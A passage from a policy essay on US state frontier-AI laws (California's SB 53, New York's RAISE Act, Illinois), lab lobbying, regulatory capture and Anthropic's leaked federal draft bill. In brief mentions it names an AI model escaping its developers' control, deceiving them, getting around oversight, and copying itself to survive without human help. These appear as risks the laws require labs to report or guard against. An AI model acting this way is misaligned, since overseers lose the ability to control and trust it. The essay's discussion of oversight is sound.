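| Incident reports to government | At the lab's discretion | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Outside evaluation | At the lab's discretion | Expected, with exceptions | Company describes its approach; Illinois adds a yearly audit |
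| Whistleblower protection | Internal policies at some labs | Encouraged as part of a healthy "risk culture" | In California's and Illinois's laws, but not in the RAISE Act |

Leading labs were already doing most of what the first three rows describe. California requires developers to publish a report on each new model, and they can meet this duty by including the information in the model's system card, a type of document that labs invented.

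The lower rows list more new requirements. Before SB 53, labs had no standing duty to tell a state government when a model escaped their control or deceived them in a dangerous way. The law creates that duty and requires a report within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

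Anthropic already let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promised not to retaliate. But California's law lets protected employees take their concerns to the Attorney General and sue if the company punishes them. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. A company policy can't give employees this protection, because the company could change the policy or ignore it.

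The laws also cover dangers that a lab's own policy may omit. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2026 policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and dropped its references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing without making them a formal category. SB 53 covers all of these, so Anthropic addresses nuclear and cyber threats in a separate document for complying with the law.

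In at least one respect, a lab's practice may have followed the law. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic promised to publish a "Risk Report" every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund find the contents broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU Code expect companies to report to officials. Anthropic gives other reasons for the reports, so the timing may be a coincidence. But anyone who compares a law with a lab's current practice, rather than its practice before the law, may conclude that the lab shaped the law when it was complying with it.

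### What legislators took out

The framework requirement was added to SB 53 during drafting. According to the version summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the early bill protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, but did not require a framework. A later version required large developers to publish a "safety and security protocol" describing their testing procedures "in specific detail". The next version added a yearly independent audit, starting in 2030, and the one after that removed it.

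In September 2025 the legislature replaced the protocol with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how a developer "approaches" a list of subjects. The official summary no longer included a requirement for specific detail and now mentioned "industry-consensus best practices". The same amendments narrowed the whistleblower protections from all employees to those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents.

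These changes brought the bill closer to what labs already did, but others moved it further away. The September amendments also added the reports on internal use. The early bill counted only harms to more than 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the number of people to 50.

New York removed more from its bill. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. It also required developers to have safeguards against such harm and to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency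 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

The legislature could have addressed that reasonable complaint by defining "unreasonable risk", which a developer could interpret in many ways. Instead, it deleted the prohibition and adopted California's text, which requires a developer to explain how it decides whether to release a model but allows it to release a dangerous one. California had also considered a ban, in the vetoed SB 1047.

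Audits have a similar history. An early draft of the RAISE Act required them every year. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the requirement disappeared after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois then became the first state to require audits.

Illinois is also the only state where a published account links a lab to particular amendments. According to a local news report, Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the amendments clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect a company's confidential information. They responded to concerns from Anthropic, but also from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, an advocacy group.

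The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would suit a lab very well in some respects, but it is probably stricter than one a lab would have written alone. A developer may make auditors read documents on its premises and may restrict their note-taking. But the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result, and must get unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer must also publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

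### A policy that the company can rewrite

Suppose a state law required every developer whose model failed a certain test to install certain safeguards before training the model further. A developer that came to regret this practice would have to persuade the legislature, or an agency with the power to amend the rule, before it could do something different.

California's law requires a large developer to follow its own framework but lets it choose the thresholds, tests and safeguards in it. The developer can make a material change without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The laws in New York and Illinois contain the same rule.

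Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can act against a framework that omits one of the ten required subjects, or against a company that breaks its framework or misleads the public about it, but nothing in the law lets the state reject a framework for being weak. If a lab promises in its framework to have two outside organisations test every new model and then hires only one, the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1m per violation. A second lab that says it will consider outside testing where appropriate, and never hires anyone, has apparently not violated the law, even though its models have had less scrutiny.

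New York's law may turn out to be somewhat stricter. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, creates a dedicated office, and includes rulemaking authority. The EU Code goes further. A company that signs it still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them to the AI Office and may go ahead with a model only if the model meets them.

Anthropic gave the American arrangement an early test on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0 and withdrew the promise to pause on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy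 turns many of the old promises into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

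The old promise was also weaker than many people had thought. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A law that copied the 2024 text would have included this exception, so it might still have allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions.

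SB 53 did not prevent the change. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, and announced that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Withdrawing a promise from the voluntary policy therefore did not by itself alter the document that California enforces. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, the law would have let Anthropic remove it if the company published the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published both at once for the voluntary policy. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

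In Europe, Anthropic had signed the Code and so agreed to go ahead with a model only if an assessment found the risks acceptable. The new policy didn't release it from that commitment, but Anthropic writes the assessment itself, and in February 2026 the Commission could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models.

In the December announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that labs' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition intensified. Two months later it openly abandoned its best-known commitment, citing competition. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had reported in 2025 that the company dropped an early promise about its next level of safeguards. A correction adds that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, but hadn't highlighted it on the page that lists the policy's versions.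 SB 53 would make a change like that harder to miss if it was material and the promise was in the compliance framework. This is useful, but the law would only require the company to explain the change.

It also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that binds them. A lab risks a lawsuit whenever it falls short of its compliance framework, so a modest framework is safer than an ambitious one. It therefore makes sense for a lab to keep a cautious document for the state and an ambitious one for the public. Anthropic has a more innocent reason for having two, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk differs from its own. But any lab would have the same incentive to promise less, and the law will enforce less as more labs act on it.

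SB 53 binds each developer only to the framework it writes for itself, so it also can't resolve Anthropic's stated concern about pausing alone. The law gives no assurance that a competitor would pause too. A rule that set the same practice for every developer could give that assurance.

Anthropic's revisions to its own policy illustrate a possible drawback of such a rule. Its first policy, in 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards, and made it a reason only for further testing. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. Version 3.4 of the policy, issued in July 2026, was the fourth revision in less than five months. A legislature that had copied the 2023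 text into law would have required safeguards against a danger that the company soon considered overstated. Anthropic may have been wrong to relax the threshold, and it had a commercial interest in doing so, but no statute could have kept up with that many revisions.

### When following industry procedure counts as obeying the law

Legislators can deliberately write company practice into a law, but it can also enter later through the way officials and courts interpret that law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happened in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but did not specify what an employer had to do to prevent it. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies, opening equal-opportunity offices and setting up internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another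 until they became standard.

Judges then began to treat the measures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman and colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference grew. In 1998 the Supreme Court made an employer's efforts to prevent and correct harassment, such as a complaint procedure, part of its defence against certain claims. Edelman called the process "legal endogeneity", because the law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

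Companies can steer the law in this way without lobbying or capture. An employer with a complaint procedure may sincerely believe that it helps, and a judge who has seen the same procedure at fifty companies may reasonably take it for the normal way to comply. But if the procedure doesn't work, employees can still be harmed.

The framework laws give company practices more recognition than the Civil Rights Act did. That Act never mentioned complaint procedures, while the opening findings of California's and New York's laws describe company frameworks as an industry best practice. All three state laws also contain a "best practices" clause, which gives officials another reason to treat whatever the largest labs do as the proper way to comply.

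Judges will probably play a smaller role than they did in employment law, where employees could sue and thousands did. Only the Attorney General can enforce the framework duties in California and Illinois, and New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue either. If anyone defers to company frameworks, it is more likely to be state officials and auditors. Illinois requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for frontier AI. Anthropic's 2026 policy says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for external review of its Risk Reports. The first few auditors will have to decide what a good framework looks like, and the largest labs' frameworks are the obvious examples.

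There is some evidence that procedures inside AI companies can fail in the way Edelman described. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies in the United States. They had often set up reviews, documentation and technical tools, but these frequently didn't change the products, because the people running the reviews had no authority over the product teams. The interviewees worked mostly on harms such as unfairness, not catastrophic risk, and a safety framework that lets executives block a release has more force than an ethics review. Still, an auditor who checked only that the reviews had taken place would have passed many of these companies.

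In the same interviews, the prospect of regulation was one of the few things that persuaded product teams, which is an argument for such laws. A safety team that can point to SB 53 may win arguments it would have lost when the framework was voluntary, even if the law requires only what the company has already promised.

No one can yet tell whether endogeneity will occur. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties begin in 2028. SB 53's findings also give officials a reason not to defer to developers, because the sentence that praises voluntary frameworks adds that some developers' reporting is not "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

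### Why the texts might resemble the frameworks

The innocent explanation for why legislators copied the frameworks is that they had nothing better. When they began drafting, no government had a tested method for deciding whether a frontier model was safe to release, and the labs had at least written their methods down. A state without its own team of AI scientists probably could not have devised thresholds for biological weapons. Requiring companies to publish their methods was also a sensible way to find out which ones worked.

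The idea also came partly from outside the labs. METR, a nonprofit evaluator then called ARC Evals, helped develop responsible scaling policies in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt them. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists three official sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. All three are advocacy groups. The bill also followed the recommendations of a working group that the governor had appointed after vetoing SB 1047.

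This is strong evidence that labs did not impose the framework model on reluctant legislators, but weaker evidence that they had no influence, because the outside experts and the companies belong to a fairly small community. Holden Karnofsky, for example, publicly argued for commitments of this type while at the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 and later led development of version 3.0 at Anthropic. People who move between these jobs can be sincere and still share assumptions that an outsider would question, such as the belief that a company should set its own thresholds.

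Several features of the texts fit the innocent explanation well. The incident reports, legal protection for whistleblowers, reports on internal use and audits in Illinois all go beyond what labs had been doing, and the list of risks is longer than Anthropic's. Legislators who only wanted to approve existing practice would have had no reason to add these provisions.

Other features suggest that the labs' interests had some effect. California's bill lost its audit requirement and its demand for specific detail during drafting, and New York's lost its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Each of these provisions would have required labs to do something new or limited their discretion. A drafter concerned only with the best available practice would also have considered the most demanding part of the frameworks, the promise to stop if safeguards were not ready. Sixteen companies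 made that promise in Seoul. The EU Code includes a version of it, but no American state law does.

Lobbying is not the only possible reason for these omissions. Legislators may have doubted that a court could judge whether a risk was unreasonable, or feared another veto. If lobbying was the cause, the result looks more like a weakened law than one copied from the labs' best practice. The laws adopted the form of the frameworks but let each company decide how much to promise.

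Because developers write their own frameworks, a lab can't easily use these laws to entrench itself. Under SB 53, a competitor large enough to be covered can comply by writing a much less demanding framework than Anthropic's and following it faithfully. A future rule with more substantive requirements would be an exception. Illinois's engrossed bill would let a developer satisfy the whole Act by complying with a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated, as long as the federal text requires equally strict audits and incident reports. A lab that wanted to make its own methods compulsory would gain far more from writing that federal text than from the current state laws.

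## Whether the labs have sought stricter or weaker rules

The critics' fourth premise is that labs want rules that burden their competitors, not simply weaker rules. The record since 2023 suggests that most labs have simply wanted weaker rules. Anthropic's position is harder to interpret. In October 2026, Politico published draft federal rules that Anthropic had been showing confidentially to members of Congress, and AI safety advocates attacked them as too weak.

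### What each motive would lead a lab to ask for

| Explanation | The lab would support | The lab would oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Strict rules that reach its rivals | Exemptions for those rivals |
| Dilution | Voluntary schemes, delay, and preemption with little in its place | Almost any binding duty |
| Steering | Duties it already meets | Duties that would make it change |
| Sincere concern | Rules that bind the lab itself, even at a cost | Loopholes, including ones it could use |

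These predictions overlap. As the example on compliance costs showed, a lab can gain from a rule that costs it money, so supporting such a rule doesn't prove that the lab is sincere. A sincere lab might also oppose a strict bill because it thinks the bill would fail or backfire. And a lab that adopts a practice and then asks for a law requiring it will look as if it is steering, whatever its reasons.

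A speech in favour of regulation is weak evidence, because a company gives up almost nothing by making it. A letter asking for particular amendments is stronger evidence, since it shows what the company wants changed, and a confidential draft is stronger still, because the company didn't write it to impress the public.

### OpenAI's retreat from licensing

The best-known evidence for entrenchment is Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a federal agency that would license the development of models above a certain capability level and could revoke licences. Licensing is a classic barrier to entry, but Altman also asked the senators not to burden small companies and open-source projects, and said the rules should fall on the leading developers, including OpenAI.

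Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, published a more detailed plan the same month. It would have required licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that ran them. Microsoft rents out data centres, so this rule could have brought it customers and kept out rivals.

In Europe, OpenAI asked for less regulation. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had sent EU officials a paper the previous September, arguing that GPT-3, one of its language models, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. About a week after the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. OpenAI's positions in the US and Europe were compatible because it wanted strict rules mainly for models that nobody had built yet and light rules for the models it was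 selling.

OpenAI soon moved away from licensing, and from any plan it may have had to use licences against its competitors. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with a federal office. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful models.

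OpenAI's August 2025 letter about SB 53 is a clearer case of steering. OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both, while Meta had refused to sign the Code. The proposal would have let OpenAI's existing commitments count as compliance, while a rival without them would have had to meet California's requirements separately. But the advantage would have been small, since SB 53 mostly lets companies set their own requirements.

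OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House also contained the most direct request to exclude a competitor. It described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-controlled and recommended that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that create security risks. There are real security arguments for such a ban, but OpenAI would profit from it even if those arguments were wrong, because DeepSeek gives away models that some of OpenAI's customers could use instead.

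In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes its central idea as "reverse federalism", which means writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI already had to comply with California's law and was about to face New York's, so it was asking to keep roughly the rules it already had or would soon have. The steering explanation predicts that OpenAI would resist anything much stricter, and it seems to have done so in Massachusetts. A proposal there would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic was at odds with Google and OpenAI over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

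Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 Google also asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws. Meta argued that SB 1047 would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, as Meta had done with Llama. That argument would be more expected from a new entrant than from a company of Meta's size. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, although it would have covered his company xAI.

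### Anthropic's record in the states

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. Its letter, quoted in a discussion under the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under this approach, the state would hold a company responsible if it caused a catastrophe, rather than decide in advance which precautions it had to take. The legislature made some of the changes Anthropic wanted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

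Anthropic's request weakened the bill, which is consistent with dilution. Amodei gave a different explanation in a long post in December 2026. The Chinese news site Ifeng published a translation in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). Amodei wrote that he had concluded the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral about it, and all of them hated it. He says he spent weeks on the bill, wrote several alternative designs and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict.

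The veto supports Amodei's reading of the politics, but it also means that the concessions did not produce a law. His account leaves open whether Anthropic would have wanted enforcement before any harm had occurred if such a bill had been politically easier to pass. In its letter, Anthropic objected to such enforcement in principle, on the grounds that companies were still working out which practices were best.

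SB 53 was an easier choice for Anthropic, which endorsed it as a way to formalize what it was already doing, as steering predicts. Anthropic also praised the bill's exemptions for start-ups, which entrenchment against start-ups does not predict. But according to Amodei's December post, Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to the bill. The bill's author then had to compromise to make at least one other large AI company neutral.

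If Amodei's account is right, it helps explain why SB 53 lost some of its stricter provisions. Legislators would have needed one more large lab to accept the bill, so the least reluctant of the remaining labs could have limited how strict it was. Amodei has a stake in the matter and doesn't name the company or the provisions, but his account is consistent with what the other labs were asking for at the time.

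Anthropic was more critical of New York's original RAISE Act. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that key definitions were vague and that a company might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan. He also said the penalties could threaten smaller companies, though the bill's sponsors replied that they had written it to exclude small companies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the law in December, after the governor agreed to bring it close to California's.

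The two companies were much further apart on preemption. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*. According to the December post, Anthropic has since promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing Illinois's law. These efforts are hard to explain as dilution. They also don't fit simple steering very well, because Illinois requires yearly audits and the Massachusetts proposal would require outside evaluations even more often.

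### Campaign money

Political donations show a similar split. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100m in commitments. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees to support candidates friendly to the industry.

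In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20m to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In a December post, Amodei described the company's political funding as a counterweight to Leading the Future.

Leading the Future's money is good evidence that its donors, at least, want weaker rules. But Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI start-ups, so it may share their reasons for opposing state laws as well as those of established companies. Anthropic's donation is more ambiguous, because a company would fund candidates who want regulation if it feared catastrophe or if it expected regulation to hurt its rivals more than itself.

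### The bill already before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would have required large labs to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported. It also included a three-year preemption clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

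In July the two sponsors turned the frontier AI provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers' duties depend on their size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the sponsors also promised "a uniform national standard" to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill was still in committee when Politico published Anthropic's draft.

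### What Anthropic's draft would do

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a licence |
| Standards | Commerce may not set any, for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model | Evaluators must meet licensing standards |
| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court | The Commerce Secretary has emergency power to suspend or limit a model |
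| Danger required | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage | Imminent risk of harm on the same scale |
| Preemption | Overrides state frontier AI laws and stops states and their courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides state frontier AI laws |

Most of this comparison is based on Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) and PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary of the other bill.

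Under Anthropic's draft, a lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

The critics objected even more strongly to the clauses on blocking models. Under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous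 model than it is under existing law.

Preemption made the other weaknesses worse. The draft would have overridden the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and only Congress, not a federal agency, could have replaced them with stricter standards. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

The draft's thresholds of 50 people and $1bn also appear in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, which weakens a popular complaint about them. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quoted the thresholds and called the bill a bad joke. The important difference between the three is who has to prove what before the government can act.

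The draft is surprising if the labs want rules that entrench them, because registration without a licence and lightly regulated audits would be cheap for an entrant to comply with. David Sacks's complaint that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley suggests that it could still favour incumbents, since smaller companies would then have to comply too.

The draft also gave Anthropic no easy way to make its own oversight methods compulsory, because it did not give any agency the power to write standards. The FRONTIER Act's licensing system protects better against lenient audits, but someone has to decide what a licensed auditor must check, and the labs would want to influence that decision. The critics' remedy for a weak law would therefore give the labs a new opportunity to shape the rules. Under Anthropic's draft, any such influence would be more informal, since evaluators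 who depend on the labs for business would learn to expect whatever the labs already do.

### Anthropic's reply

When the draft bill leaked, an Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, published in June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

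*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a fuller answer from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. He promised to revise the preemption clause so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress wouldn't vote for a bill that left the states unconstrained.

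Cimino compared the draft's approach to blocking with how courts handle urgent workplace or chemical dangers. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that American workplace-safety law lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

Amodei later defended the role of courts on different grounds in the December post. He argued that agencies with arbitrary power to block a product often become lax because nobody forces them to be rigorous, while agencies that must justify their decisions to a court tend to be stricter in practice. This can happen, but the history of chemical regulation gives a strong reason for doubt, because it suggests that an agency may stop trying if a court demands too much proof. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos after a decade of work. A federal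 appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, largely because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome rule. The agency did not complete another ban under that provision before Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

Anthropic had a particular reason to fear an agency with broad discretion. Earlier in 2026, the White House had used export-control law to order the company to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says Anthropic withdrew the models from all users to ensure compliance. When the framework appeared, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was also fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to go public.

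A company can want strict rules in general and still want protection from a government that has treated it badly. None of the four explanations quite covers this motive. In the draft, it had the same result as dilution, because the government would find it harder to stop any company's model.

Amodei has since admitted two mistakes: the draft looked too much like a finished bill, and its preemption clause was too broad. He says he hadn't read the draft because it was only one piece of a longer process, and that he would have read every word of a bill Anthropic seriously meant to pass. This seems at odds with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on the policies in the bill. Amodei also says that Anthropic's private advocacy has always matched its published positions, but by his own account the preemption clause, which the public learned about through a leak, went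 too far.

### The proposals that followed

Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he suggested that legislation might require five things: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators who work inside each lab with access like an employee's, a limit on how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and government power to hold back dangerous models. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. In a December post, he adds that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further.

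These proposals are much stricter than the leaked draft, and several would burden Anthropic heavily. A lab that can't use its best model for research loses time, and outsiders with an employee's access will see things it would prefer to keep private. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but thinks it doesn't go far enough, and wants a pause followed by an international agreement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception outside the company.

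The essay also describes a deliberate path from company practice to law. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators voluntarily before asking Congress to require them, and it has taken first steps toward the other principles. Amodei calls the wider strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a practice and competitors feel pressure to copy it. If Congress does require embedded evaluators, Anthropic will already have experience with them, while some rivals may have to start from nothing. Anthropic would then have steered the law toward its own practice, even if it adopted that practice for good reasons.

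The speed limit would let followers catch up if it applied only to the most advanced labs, but it would tend to preserve the leaders' advantage if it applied to everyone. A leading lab could therefore want a universal limit for commercial reasons, and a lab worried about safety would want one too.

### The charge of capture

David Sacks, the presidential adviser and venture capitalist, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was harming start-ups. He also called the November 2026 proposals "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei answered in the December post that he had read public choice economics while working on SB 1047 to see whether the accusation made sense. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics apply the idea to AI in a way that makes almost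 no sense.

Sacks and Amodei both overstate their case. When Sacks first made the charge, the laws Anthropic had endorsed exempted start-ups from their strictest duties, and he offered no evidence that the company intended to harm start-ups. But Amodei dismisses the theory too quickly, because an exemption for start-ups would not stop a lab from using a strict rule against a large competitor.

Dean Ball, the policy researcher who wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argued in 2025 that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition. The AI record mostly supports this. Companies have asked for delay, narrower duties and federal law that overrides state law far more often than for anything that would shut out a rival. The licensing proposals of 2023 and OpenAI's request about Chinese models are exceptions. Older exceptions include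 Mark Zuckerberg's 2021 suggestion that online platforms should keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had systems for finding unlawful content. Facebook had already spent billions on such systems, though Zuckerberg added that the requirements could vary with a platform's size.

Ball's point is about what firms ask for, but barriers can arise even if no firm asks for them. In his paper, Ball himself expects the leading firms' practices and technical standards to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry.

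### Which explanation fits which company

Google and Meta are the clearest cases of labs seeking weaker rules. OpenAI has also mostly sought lighter rules, and since 2025 it has tried to have its existing commitments count as compliance. Its 2023 licensing proposal would be serious evidence that it wanted rules to entrench its position if it had kept pursuing the idea, but it later lobbied in the opposite direction. Microsoft's plan to license data centres had a more obvious commercial use, but it was a single proposal from 2023, and Microsoft sells computing, so its interests differ from those of most labs.

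Anthropic's motives are harder to classify than those of the other labs. It has supported rules that other labs opposed and that would cost it money, and it has given $20m to candidates who want more regulation. Sincere concern explains this better than a wish to weaken the rules does. A wish to steer the rules would explain its support for SB 53 and some of its November proposals, but not its work for stricter state bills. The October draft counts against Anthropic. The company wrote it privately for legislators, and it made the government's strongest power difficult to use and overrode state laws more broadly than Anthropic's public position allowed.

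Anthropic could have taken its position in Massachusetts sincerely or to slow down OpenAI, and its isolation from the other labs doesn't settle which. If strict rules helped all incumbents, one would expect the labs to lobby for them together, and they haven't. But in the worked example, a leading lab would support a rule that a large competitor with weaker oversight opposed.

A better test would be whether Anthropic has supported a strict rule that burdened it more than its large rivals. Nothing in its record so far clearly meets that test. Its work in support of the Illinois audits comes closest, since an honest auditor can embarrass any lab. But a lab that thinks its safety practices are the best in the industry has the least to fear from an audit.

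## The labs' plan for a standards body of their own

Auditors need a standard to audit against, and in 2026 the leading labs offered to help write one. At a mid-year G7 meeting, AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight duties with companies through a common system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the governments to accept the offer if officials and civil society could take part and someone could enforce the standards. In July, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan for the United States. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on a standards body together.

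### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a US body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, since the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he envisaged a majority of independent members and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

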